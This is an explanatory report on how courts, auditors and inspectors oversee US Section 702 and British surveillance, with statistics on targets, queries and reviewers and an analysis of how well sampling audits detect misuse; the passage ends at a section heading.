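# Whether human oversight of intelligence agencies can keep pace with automated surveillance

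## What do intelligence overseers check, and when?

Intelligence overseers check whether a state's secret services obey the law when they collect and use information about people. The people under surveillance usually don't know, so they can't complain, and journalists and ordinary courts seldom see the evidence. Democracies therefore give the job to a few bodies that are allowed to see secrets: courts, inspectors, committees of legislators and expert boards. These bodies rely mostly on small human staffs who read records after the event. The agencies use more and more software to collect, search and interpret communications, and this software has recently come to include large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Whether the overseers can keep up depends first on what they check.

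The best-documented case is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under earlier court approvals and the same rules.

### One message, from target to deletion

In a hypothetical case, a trader in Dubai buys machine parts for a foreign missile programme and uses an American email service to write to a sales manager in Ohio.

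The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) does its main work before any analyst has heard of the trader. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the intelligence agencies' public guide to the programme, describes the process. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, send the court certifications that list the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. They also submit three sets of rules. Targeting procedures govern how agencies choose people to watch, querying procedures govern searches of the stored data, and minimisation procedures limit how long agencies may keep information about Americans and with whom they may share it. The judges check whether the certifications and procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches,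 and explain their decision in a written opinion.

This is prior authorisation, meaning approval that an agency must get before it acts. But the judges approve the rules for a year and never see the trader's name. For an ordinary FISA wiretap, under Title I of the Act, the government must instead show a judge probable cause that the particular target is a foreign power or its agent.

The agencies choose the trader themselves, a step called targeting. An analyst must establish that the trader is not a U.S. person (mainly a citizen or lawful permanent resident), that he is outside the United States, and that he is likely to have or receive intelligence of a kind the court has certified. Every targeting request goes through the National Security Agency (NSA), where three trained analysts review it and record their decision. The Justice Department later reads every record.

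The government then serves the email company with a directive, an order to hand over the trader's communications. The company may challenge the directive before the FISA Court. If it just refuses, the court can compel it to comply and hold it in contempt.

The agency collects the message to Ohio with the rest of the target's mail, although nobody chose to collect the sales manager's correspondence. Agencies call this incidental collection, meaning the capture of communications of people who are not targets because they were in contact with one. Oversight misses it because nobody makes a separate decision that overseers could inspect. Overseers also have no total to check. The agencies concede in their guide that they have found no accurate and repeatable way to estimate how often incidental collection happens, and they add that any method must not itself invade Americans' privacy.

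The message is now stored in a database, with the manager's name and words intact. Only analysts trained in the minimisation and querying rules may see it. The FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center receive only a small portion of what the NSA collects, so an FBI agent could find this message only if the trader falls within the Bureau's work.

Suppose he does, and an FBI agent looking into the Ohio firm runs a query, or a search of data already collected, for the manager's email address. Since the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, the agent must opt in to search Section 702 data, which reduces accidental searches. An FBI lawyer must approve searches run in batches and searches that touch sensitive people such as academics or religious figures. The Bureau's Deputy Director must personally approve some searches, including those about journalists, political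 campaigns and domestic public officials. At the NSA, the legal and compliance offices must clear U.S. persons' names and addresses before analysts may use them to search the contents of messages. All of these approvals come from within the agency rather than from a judge. If the agent had searched for the trader's address instead, the opt-in step would still have applied, but not the additional rules for search terms associated with a U.S. person.

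The query log records who ran the search, what they searched for, when and why. Overseers then begin after-the-fact review, the examination of records once the surveillance or search has taken place. Justice Department staff must audit every FBI query about a U.S. person within 180 days. They and staff from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also review compliance at least every two months at each agency that holds the raw data. When they find a query that broke the rules, even through a typing error, the government reports it to Congress and the FISA Court.

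If the message turns out to matter, an analyst writes it into an intelligence report and replaces the manager's name with "named U.S. person #1", which officials call masking. A reader at another agency can ask for the name, and the NSA's systems record who receives it. Prosecutors can use the material in court only with the Attorney General's approval, and only in cases about national security or a few other very serious crimes. A trial is one of the few times someone outside the government learns of the surveillance and can challenge it. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) reports only six criminal proceedings in which the government gave notice in 2025 that it intended to use certain FISA information.

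The agencies must delete the raw message after a set period, whatever the nationality of its sender and recipients.

### A lapsed statute and a running programme

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and in 2026 Congress let it lapse. The law was originally due to expire on 20 April. Republican defections sank a five-year and an 18-month extension, and Congress then passed a stopgap to 30 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The Senate refused to accept it, partly because the House had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and the two chambers agreed on a second stopgap, according to the public radio report *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (KIOS, 2026). Democratic support then collapsed when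 President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In the final days, the House failed to pass another short extension, and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Collection did not stop when Section 702 was repealed because Congress had included a transition clause when it created the law in 2008. Under that clause, any order, authorisation or directive in force at the time of repeal stays in force until its own expiry date. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sets out the consequences. The FISA Court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. That approval still stands, companies must still obey directives, and the court keeps its power to supervise.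 The court had already held in 2008 that similar language in an earlier, expired surveillance law allowed it to enforce directives issued before the expiry.

Sledge gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, without a new statute, the government would generally need a Title I order for each target. That procedure suits a few named suspects, but ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025.

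Congress does not appear to have acted since. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article of 4 December on the community news site anoni.net, treats renewal as still undecided, although its facts about the negotiations date from 18 November. Supporters hope to attach renewal to the yearly defence policy bill. That bill was unfinished in early December, and negotiators were considering joining it to a government funding measure due on 11 December, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Much of the hurry is because control of both chambers passes from Republicans to Democrats on 3 January. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want renewal before then. A coalition of 27 groups wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose using the defence bill,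 according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The groups expect the next Congress to be more willing to require warrants for searches about Americans.

The Section 702 renewal that the House passed in April would also have changed how FBI searches are checked. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter digest, lists its main points: ODNI would review every FBI search about a U.S. person each month, FBI lawyers would replace supervisors in approving those searches, and knowing violations would become crimes. Apart from the criminal penalties, these provisions give more work to executive branch officials, without giving the court or Congress any new way to inspect the searches directly.

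### Who does the checking

An overseer stands outside an agency's chain of command, but the most complete checking already happens inside. The NSA's compliance officers and the FBI's lawyers are internal compliance staff, meaning employees of an agency or its ministry who report to its leadership. For most purposes, the Justice Department's reviewers belong in the same group. Their department is the FBI's parent, and although they stand outside the NSA, they and the NSA both ultimately answer to the President. When officials say that the government reviews 100 per cent of targeting decisions and of queries about U.S. persons, they are describing the work of these internal staff and Justice Department reviewers.

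The FISA Court is the only American overseer that can block collection before it begins. Its judges can return a certification for correction, and they consider the programme's past breaches when they review the next one. They must also appoint *amici curiae*, outside advisers who give the court a view other than the government's. But the judges rely on the government's reports of breaches to learn what agencies did under the approved rules.

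Inspectors general work inside a department or agency, and the agencies' guide classifies them as internal oversight. This report counts them as overseers, though imperfect ones, because Congress requires them to report to it as well as to the head of their agency. They can open their own investigations and demand records that a judge or legislator would not think to request. They can also examine how well the compliance office does its job of checking whether individual queries met the rules.

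Legislative committees monitor the programme in less detail than other overseers and rarely examine single cases. The intelligence and judiciary committees receive regular reports on the programme's use and on every breach. Since 2024, the FBI has also had to send them query figures each quarter and a yearly account of how it disciplined staff for improper queries. Unlike any other overseer, the committees can rewrite the law, cut funding, and question officials in public.

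The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an expert body, receives regular reports on Section 702 as part of its remit over counter-terrorism programmes. It published a long public study of the Section 702 programme in September 2023. The Board cannot forbid anything. Its influence comes from its access to secrets and its freedom to write at length about a whole system, so later arguments about Section 702 often start from its findings.

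Britain combines several of these jobs in one office. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs an interception warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. The British call this two-step approval the double lock. The judge considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and employs inspectors, who later visit the agencies, go through records and report serious errors. So the office that approves a warrant can later find out how the agency used it, which no American overseer can do in quite the same way.

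The contrast is smaller for bulk interception, the closest British equivalent to Section 702, because the judge again approves a broad warrant and does not review each foreigner whose messages an analyst selects. But an analyst generally needs a separate warrant, also approved by a judge, to select the content of messages from the bulk data when the target is in the British Islands. Section 702 does not give the Ohio sales manager this protection.

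### What "keeping pace" means

Oversight keeps pace if it does not get worse as agencies collect more data and leave more of the searching to software. The rest of this discussion uses four tests of whether oversight has gotten worse, and an arrangement can pass one while failing another.

The first is coverage, the share of an agency's activity that a reviewer can examine. The Justice Department's 100 per cent is a share of logged queries, so it leaves out any that were never recorded. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, so the true number might be much higher than the official one. The FISA Court reportedly raised a related problem in March 2026, when it objected to filtering tools that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the records a query requires.

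Even a reviewer who has the record of a serious abuse may not recognise it. An agent who wants to read a former partner's mail, or a politician's, will record a plausible false reason, and the lie can be discovered only if somebody compares the entry with the facts of the case. That reviewers catch typing errors is weak evidence that they would catch such a lie. Oversight is nominal if it exists in law and produces reports but cannot detect or stop serious misuse.

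Oversight is timely if it discovers a violation soon enough to matter. With a limit of 180 days, an improper search in May may come to light in November. That delay is tolerable if the violation was a careless look at a stranger's email, but not if it was a search on a candidate's staff before an election, because the harm is already done. Delay also affects legislators. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the statutory deadline to declassify the court's March opinion passed in September without publication. The opinion was still secret in late November, while Congress was bargaining over renewal.

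The last test is whether anything changes after an overseer finds a fault. The consequence can be as small as an analyst repeating a training course, or as large as the court withholding approval or Congress letting the power lapse. Congress let it lapse in June, more because of deadlock than by intent. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. That may change when the court's approvals expire in March.

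## How much surveillance is there for each person who reviews it?

The United States publishes how many targets it has under Section 702 and how often its agencies search the data collected for information about Americans, but it publishes much less about how many people check this work. Only the surveillance side of the ratio is therefore fairly well known. Targets have nearly tripled since 2017, while FBI searches about U.S. persons fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

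### What the official numbers count

ODNI compiles the American figures in its yearly transparency report. In the table below, the 2017 target estimate comes from an earlier edition, the 2021 FBI figure from the Dayton Daily News, and the 2022 FBI figure from ODNI's one-page summary, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026). The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Measure | Earlier years | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
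|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 129,080 (2017) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI query terms about U.S. persons | 2,964,643 (2021); 119,383 (2022) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center query terms about U.S. persons, for the contents of messages | | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA queries about U.S. persons, metadata only | | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
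| Targets of individual FISA orders | | 759 | 602 | 606 |

The number of Section 702 targets has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020, when the pandemic was probably one reason for the dip. In 2025 it grew by about 58,000, or 20 per cent. Some of that growth may have come from a change Congress made in 2024, when it widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in opioids, cocaine and similar drugs. In February 2025 the FISA Court rejected the government's first application to collect on this subject, because the NSA's and CIA's rules didn't state the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. ODNI doesn't break its target count down by subject, so the effect of the change is unknown.

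A target can be a person, a group or a foreign power. Analysts reach it through a "selector", such as a phone number or an email address. Officials count a man who uses three email addresses as one target if they know that all three are his, and as three targets if they don't. ODNI prefers this method because it lowers the risk of understating how many people the agencies target. It probably overstates the number somewhat, although a single target may be an organisation with many members.

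ODNI first reported nearly 3.4 million FBI queries for 2021, according to Fox News. After feedback on that number, it switched to a method closer to the one other agencies use, which counts each search term once per reporting year, however many times FBI staff search for it. The new method reduced the 2021 figure to 2,964,643 and the 2022 figure from about 204,000 to 119,383. Much of the 2021 total came from one investigation of attempted intrusions into critical infrastructure, in which analysts ran about 1.9 million queries on potential victims, according to the Dayton Daily News. Excluding those queries still leaves more than a million for 2021 by either method.

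EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the new method leaves out repeat searches for the same person. The objection is sound for measuring the work of review, because an agent may have a good reason to search for someone in March and a bad one in October, and an auditor has to check both searches. If the ratio between the two methods' counts were still the same as in 2022, the 7,413 terms counted for 2025 would correspond to roughly 12,700 searches.

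Another FBI rule pushes the count up. Agents can run many searches in a batch, and if one term in the batch concerns a U.S. person, the FBI's systems count every search in it as a U.S. person query. ODNI gives the example of a batch with one American and 49 foreigners, which adds 50 to the total. The FBI approved 3,486 batch queries in 2025, so the effect could be large. The published figure misses some searches about Americans and includes some that aren't about them, and ODNI doesn't provide enough detail to correct for either.

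The other agencies count differently. The NSA counts each search term that its lawyers have approved for use on the contents of messages, even if no analyst uses it. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center count only terms that their staff have used. For metadata (records of who contacted whom and when), the NSA counts every search, so a phone number that analysts search 15 times adds 15 to the total. One American can also account for ten terms in any of these counts, through a name, a passport number and several phone numbers and email addresses. Adding the rows of the table together therefore makes little sense, and it is safer to compare the figures within one row over time.

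### How many people do the reviewing

ODNI's transparency report and its one-page summary don't give a headcount or budget for the people who do most of the checking in the United States. These are the Justice Department's reviewers and the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which also reviews every FBI query about a U.S. person.

Some outside overseers disclose more. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reports its budget and inspections in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews certain decisions by ministers about intelligence work, and the commissioner's office reports the staff and spending for that task in its *2024–25 Departmental Results Report*.

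| Reviewer | Position | People | Money | Yearly work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department reviewers | Internal | Not in ODNI's figures | Not in ODNI's figures | All NSA targeting decisions and all FBI queries about U.S. persons |
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | Internal | Not in ODNI's figures | Not in ODNI's figures | All FBI queries about U.S. persons |
| FISA Court | Outside | 11 judges | Not in ODNI's figures | 278 orders under individual FISA powers and 3 on Section 702 (2025) |
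| IPCO | Outside | 13 judges for 80 days a year each, plus inspectors and other staff | £15.9 million budget (2024–25) | 393 inspections, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and Ministry of Defence (2024) |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | Outside | 4.5 full-time staff | C$1.6 million spent (2024–25) | Review of certain ministerial decisions |

These bodies do different jobs, so ranking them by size would be misleading. The Canadian office can manage with four or five people because it reviews a minister's reasons for approving an activity. It would need a much larger staff to inspect everything an agency did under that approval.

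The same difference exists within the FISA Court. Its 278 orders under the individual FISA powers in 2025 concerned an estimated 606 targets, while its three Section 702 orders, two approvals and a refusal, dealt only with certifications and rules. The judges don't review the 349,823 Section 702 targets one by one, so the average of about 32,000 targets for each of the 11 judges means little.

IPCO has a larger budget than its Canadian counterpart, but it also has to oversee about 600 public authorities, including police forces, local councils and prisons. Only about one inspection in eleven concerned the intelligence agencies or the Ministry of Defence, which together received 17,330 warrants and other authorisations in 2024. That is about 480 authorisations for each of those inspections. The ratio is rough, since one inspection can examine many warrants and one warrant can cover an entire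 bulk programme, but it gives a sense of how selective an outside inspector has to be.

IPCO's resources are shrinking while its total workload grows. Public authorities received 271,692 authorisations in 2020 and 363,656 in 2024, an increase of about a third. IPCO's allocation for staff pay hasn't changed since 2017, and its overall budget for 2025–26 is about 4 per cent lower than the year before. In October 2024 it cut the number of judges from 15 to 13 and each judge's yearly commitment from 90 days to 80, reducing their combined time by 23 per cent, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO says approvals haven't suffered, but it warns that further cuts would probably change its service, perhaps by making inspections less frequent or shallower.

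The number of inspections has held steady so far. IPCO carried out 380 in 2022, according to its *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* (2024), and 393 two years later. The number of inspections is a poor measure of how thorough they are, because each visit by an inspection team counts as one inspection, whatever it examines. IPCO has also increased the number of inspections it carries out remotely.

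Police and other law enforcement agencies account for nearly all of the British growth, mainly through requests for communications data, the British term for records of who contacted whom. The intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence had 18,119 authorisations in 2020, slightly more than in 2024. But the same office serves both groups, so police demand could take time away from intelligence oversight even if the intelligence agencies' own authorisations stayed flat.

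### What 1,400 targets a day means

The United States had 349,823 surveillance targets in 2025, or about 1,400 for each of 250 working days. If each target needed one ten-minute review a year and the work arrived evenly, the reviews would take about 233 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 30 people. At the 2017 number of targets, 11 people would have been enough.

The ten minutes are an invented figure, but the growth doesn't depend on them. A team that had stayed the same size since 2017, with the same tools, would now have a little over a third as much time for each target. Justice Department staff may well look at every record, as officials say, but they could be spending an hour on each one or thirty seconds. Without a published headcount, the public can't tell which is closer to the truth. Publishing the number of reviewers next to the number of targets every year would at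 least show whether the time per record was falling.

The figure of 1,400 is much weaker as an estimate of the actual daily workload, because it counts targets rather than decisions. Analysts must justify each selector separately in writing, so a target with five known email addresses requires five decisions, which makes the true number higher. But a target whom the NSA has watched for years may need no new decision to start collection, and the yearly estimate doesn't separate new targets from old ones. Software can also do part of the checking, for instance by flagging a phone that appears to have entered the United States. A human reviewer may then need to look closely at only a few difficult cases.

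The estimate also doesn't measure how much material each target brings in. ODNI gives some idea of the possible range in its figures for a smaller FISA power, under which the FISA Court can order companies to hand over business records. In 2024 the orders had an estimated five targets and produced 63,260 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, belonging to the targets or to people in contact with them. In 2025 there were three targets and 268,369 identifiers, more than four times as many. ODNI publishes no such figure for Section 702, and a reviewer who approved every target correctly might still not know how many other people's messages the agencies had collected.

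The ratio is more useful for judging what courts could do. Section 702 had nearly 600 times as many targets in 2025 as the individual FISA powers did. If judges had to approve each Section 702 target as they now approve a wiretap, the government would have to shrink the programme drastically or Congress would have to create a very different court. A proposal to require warrants only for searches about Americans would mean far fewer approvals.

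### Fewer searches, more targets

Those smaller numbers are also the best evidence that surveillance is not simply outgrowing its reviewers. The FBI's count of search terms about U.S. persons fell from almost 12,000 per working day in 2021 to about 480 in 2022 and 30 in 2025, after changes to the Bureau's systems, training and rules. Even if repeat searches raised the 2025 figure to 50 a day, a modest team could examine each one with some care. The Justice Department and the FBI's auditors now both do so, and ODNI reports a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent. Applied to the 2025 count, that rate would mean about 80 improper queries for the year.

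The growth in targets has also barely affected what the FBI can search, as measured by the number of targets whose data it receives. That number was about 10,700 in 2024 (3.67 per cent of the total) and about 10,600 in 2025 (3.02 per cent), while the NSA's total rose by a fifth.

The reply is right about FBI searches. The number that reviewers must check has fallen far enough that capacity shouldn't be the main problem, provided that the agencies log the searches. But that doesn't settle the matter for the other agencies. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center roughly doubled their content search terms about U.S. persons between 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 they had slightly more than the FBI. The comparison with the FBI is shaky because the counting rules differ, but the doubling is harder to dismiss. The Justice Department reviews all of the terms that NSA lawyers approve,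 and ODNI reviews a sample.

The decline in the FBI's searches may have ended, too. Its count rose by 34 per cent in 2025, from a low base, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The FBI didn't explain the rise in its letter to Congress, and a spokesperson declined to comment, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Part of the rise may be harmless, because the FBI ran 1,081 searches in 2025 to meet duties such as giving criminal defendants evidence that might help them, up from 113 a year earlier. Those counts include duplicates and the main total doesn't, so they can't show exactly how much of the rise came from these searches.

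ODNI's breakdown also suggests where reviewers might concentrate. In 2025, 3,934 of the FBI's search terms concerned people who were already targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, and the FBI used another 786 mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as a possible hacking victim. Roughly 2,700 terms, over a third of the total, fit neither description. Some are in this group only because of the batch rule, and the FBI didn't begin recording these categories until January. But the group also includes any Americans the FBI searched for without suspecting them or trying to protect them, and a reviewer would want to know the reasons for those searches.

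### Surveillance that never enters the count

All of these figures describe surveillance that Congress has told the agencies to count. The most obvious omission is within Section 702 itself, where ODNI's query figures cover only known or presumed U.S. persons and leave out searches about foreigners, the programme's stated targets. An analyst could run a thousand searches on the Dubai trader without changing any number in the first table, even though some of the results might be messages sent from Ohio.

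The gap is much larger for surveillance outside FISA. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the general rules for American intelligence work and is the basis for much collection abroad that FISA doesn't cover and the FISA Court doesn't approve. ODNI's transparency report covers FISA, requests to reveal masked American names, and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand certain records without going to a judge. It contains no count of targets or searches under the executive order.

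Traces of this other collection appear in two places. Requests to reveal masked names rose from 10,693 in 2023 to 14,174 in 2025, even though the later total was missing one agency's figures. That count covers intelligence reports from all sources, including collection under the executive order. The NSA also issued 4,043 reports in 2025 that drew on Section 702 and mentioned a U.S. person. But it can't readily tell from its records whether the American's identity came from Section 702 or from another source in the same report, so the legal distinction that determines what ODNI counts is partly lost in finished reports.

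This makes the trend in Section 702 an unreliable guide to overall surveillance. If the court's approvals expire in March without a new law, agencies may be able to continue some of their foreign collection under the executive order. ODNI's target count would then fall, and a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the agencies were watching fewer people.

Purchased data is left out of the count for a different reason. Companies collect location records, browsing histories and other personal details, and brokers sell them. An agency can buy this data without selecting a Section 702 target, serving a directive on an email company or asking the FISA Court for an order, which are the events that produce ODNI's statistics. Buying a file about millions of people can therefore add nothing to the totals, and later searches of that file aren't Section 702 queries.

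Britain regulates large files of this kind more directly, as bulk personal datasets. A 2024 law extended the system, including the double lock, to datasets that an intelligence agency consults but an outside organisation holds. IPCO acknowledges that in many cases auditing this use might be technically impossible, or highly undesirable for operational security. The agency may know little about the contents of a dataset it doesn't hold. It also won't want to leave a record of whom it searched for on someone else's computer, and without that record an inspector may have nothing to audit.

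Automated processing is even harder to count. Software can translate calls, match faces or rank millions of messages by likely interest before an analyst types anything. ODNI's report has no category for this work because it counts the search terms people use. The British figures are similarly limited because they record permissions to hold or examine a dataset, not how often a program processes it.

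The same 2024 law created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A draft government code suggested that the intended use of the data could be relevant to that test, and gave building machine learning models as an example. IPCO agreed that the use was relevant, but argued that training a model does not necessarily point to a low expectation of privacy and might suggest the opposite, depending on what the model is for.

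## What can a small team learn from a sample?

Reviewers with less time for each record can read a sample of a few thousand carefully and use it to estimate the rest, as pollsters do with voters, instead of skimming every record. Whether oversight keeps pace therefore depends less on the ratio of reviewers to searches than on how common violations are.

Suppose that a share p of all searches breaks the rules, and that reviewers draw n searches at random. The chance that any one of them is proper is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are proper is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is the remainder:

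1 − (1 − p)^n

If one search in 1,000 is improper, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of including at least one improper search. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of searches, so the same sample size would do for a hundred thousand searches or a hundred million. At ten minutes per record, one person could review the sample in about three months.

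A sample can expose serious abuse if the abuse leaves many entries in the log. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the Justice Department reported a series of FBI violations in 2020 and 2021, including a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In a year with three million searches, a random sample of 3,000 would include searches on about 19 of those donors.

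### Rare abuse among many searches

Now suppose that 20 searches in a million are deliberate misuse, by agents who want to read the mail of a former partner or a political enemy. The same sample of 3,000 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one. If searches grow tenfold and the number of misuses stays at 20, that chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, even though the reviewers can still measure common errors just as well.

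Even a clean sample gives only weak reassurance. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 3,000 randomly chosen searches can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one search in 1,000 is improper. If there were ten million searches, almost 10,000 could still be improper.

When the number of violations is fixed, the chance of finding one depends on the share of all records that reviewers read. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, they would have to read about 14 per cent of the log, or roughly 140,000 records out of a million and 1.4 million out of ten million. In this case the ratio of reviewers to searches does matter, and a team that doesn't grow as searches increase becomes less likely to find a violation.

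The number of improper searches might not stay at 20. If misuse grew in step with searches, the sample would do no worse at ten million searches than at one million. But the number of people tempted to abuse the system probably depends more on how many employees have access than on how many searches their software runs. Someone who used that software to run thousands of improper searches would also be easier to catch than someone who needed only a handful, which is the case sampling handles worst.

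In 2023, the FISA Court found the FBI's improvement encouraging, but noted that Justice Department reviewers could examine only a fraction of the FBI's searches, so serious violations might have gone undetected.

### Choosing which searches to read

Reviewers can improve their odds of finding misuse by sorting the records into groups and drawing a sample from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. In risk-based sampling, they read a larger share of the records in groups where misuse is more likely or would do more harm, and sometimes they read every record in a group.

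Suppose that 2,000 of the million searches are about politicians or journalists. The table shows the chance that 3,000 reviews will include at least one of the 20 misuses.

| Searches reviewed | All 20 are about politicians or journalists | None is |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from the whole million | 6% | 6% |
| 200 about politicians or journalists, 2,800 others | 88% | 5% |
| All 2,000 about politicians or journalists, 1,000 others | 100% | 2% |

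Moving 200 reviews raises the chance from 6 to 88 per cent and has very little effect elsewhere. Reading the whole group ensures that reviewers see every misuse in it, but an agent who reads a former partner's mail becomes less likely to be caught. Some of the draws should stay random so that nobody can predict and avoid them.

A risk-based sample also gives a misleading average unless reviewers weight each group by its size. An earlier official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports 96 per cent compliance in an FBI audit of "highest risk queries". If those searches were riskier than most, the rate for all searches was probably higher.

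The Justice Department already works partly this way. Every quarter it reviews all batch searches, all searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and all the "sensitive" searches that need special approval. The sensitive group is small enough to read in full. It rose from 227 searches in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

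Reviewers read searches labeled sensitive most closely, but the person running the search applies the label, so anyone who wants to hide a search has a good reason to leave it off. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an FBI employee who identified seven searches as media-related on the approval form, then ran them without the Deputy Director's approval and without marking them as sensitive in the search system. The FBI referred another employee for investigation into whether they had intentionally failed to seek approval for searches about journalists.

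### How the Justice Department and the FBI audit searches

For the full audit of searches about Americans, the Justice Department's National Security Division gets logs from the FBI each week and starts reviewing the previous week's searches. It has no direct access to the FBI's systems, so its staff ask the FBI's auditors, the agent or the agent's legal office about unclear entries.

The FBI's auditors also work from weekly data. They check whether a lawyer approved the search, whether its terms match the approved ones, and whether the agent had enough facts to justify it. During the inspector general's review, their unit had three full-time employees, three contractors, and more than a dozen vacant posts. About 9,000 searches a year is 1,500 per person, or six per working day. That seems manageable, but the unit has other audits to do and was due to lose its contractors in 2026.

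Under the 2024 law as originally enacted, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search about a U.S. person was due to end on 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the department continue the audits even if the duty ended, and the FBI said it would keep working with the department to review every such search. Reviewers still rely on samples to check searches that agents label as not being about U.S. persons.

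The results below come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. A search meets the "query standard" if the agent is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and doesn't make the search broader than necessary. A search that meets this standard can still break another rule, for instance if the agent didn't get approval.

| Reviewer and period of searches | Searches reviewed | Result |
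|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors, April 2020 to March 2021 | Sample of 2,159 | 82% met the query standard |
| FBI auditors, July 2021 to March 2022 | Sample of 558 | 96% met the query standard |
| Justice Department, April 2024 to April 2025 | All 9,089 labelled as about U.S. persons | 98.6% followed all the rules; 99.3% met the query standard |
| Justice Department, May to June 2024 | Random sample of 498 labelled as not about U.S. persons | 99.2% followed all the rules |
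| Justice Department, April 2024 to January 2025 | 10,667 with the same label, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 98.6% followed all the rules |

In the full review, 127 searches broke a rule, and 68 of those failed the query standard. Typing errors caused 37 of the 68, and in another 13 the agent left out an approved limit on the search or made it too broad. The remaining 18, about one search in 500, lacked a sufficient factual basis. These come closest to real abuse, but the FBI made no referrals for intentional or reckless misconduct in that period.

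The random sample of 498 searches gives a much less precise estimate. It contained four violations, so the true rate among such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Two of the four were mislabelled searches about U.S. persons. Across both reviews of this kind, the Justice Department found 66 such searches, or 0.6 per cent. Even this small share matters, because a mislabelled search usually gets neither the lawyer's approval nor the "100 per cent" audit, and only sampling can show how many searches that audit misses.

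### When the calculation fails

The formula works only if the log is complete, the sample is random and the reviewer can recognise a violation. However large the sample, reviewers cannot find a search that the system never recorded, and the FBI's filtering tool left searches unrecorded.

Many of the official samples come from selected field offices rather than at random from the whole Bureau. The Justice Department picks the offices and examines a few months of searches in each. It planned to visit the four largest offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, if it had enough staff. If an agent in a small office mislabels a search between visits, reviewers may never see it.

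Errors also cluster around individuals. In the 18-office review, one user was responsible for 43 of the 149 violations. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports a more extreme case. From December 2023 to May 2024, the FBI's overall violation rate was 5.29 per cent, but it would have been 1.61 per cent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. A team therefore learns less about the FBI from ten thousand searches at a few offices than from ten thousand drawn from across the bureau.

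Recognition is the hardest condition to check. If reviewers recognise only one in ten well-disguised misuses, the chance that 3,000 random reviews will expose any of the 20 in a million drops from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A tenfold growth in searches would cause the same drop. Even reading the entire log would expose only two of the 20 on average. An agency could measure this skill, which compliance rates don't capture, by planting false but plausible entries in the log and counting how many its reviewers caught.

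The FBI's disciplinary record doesn't show how common deliberate misuse is. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the Bureau decided more than 800 cases of improper searches. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. There may have been very little deliberate misuse, or reviewers may have missed most of it. They do catch some evasion. In one of the six negligence cases, an employee had labelled a search about a U.S. person as foreign to avoid writing a justification.

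### "Over 99 percent compliant"

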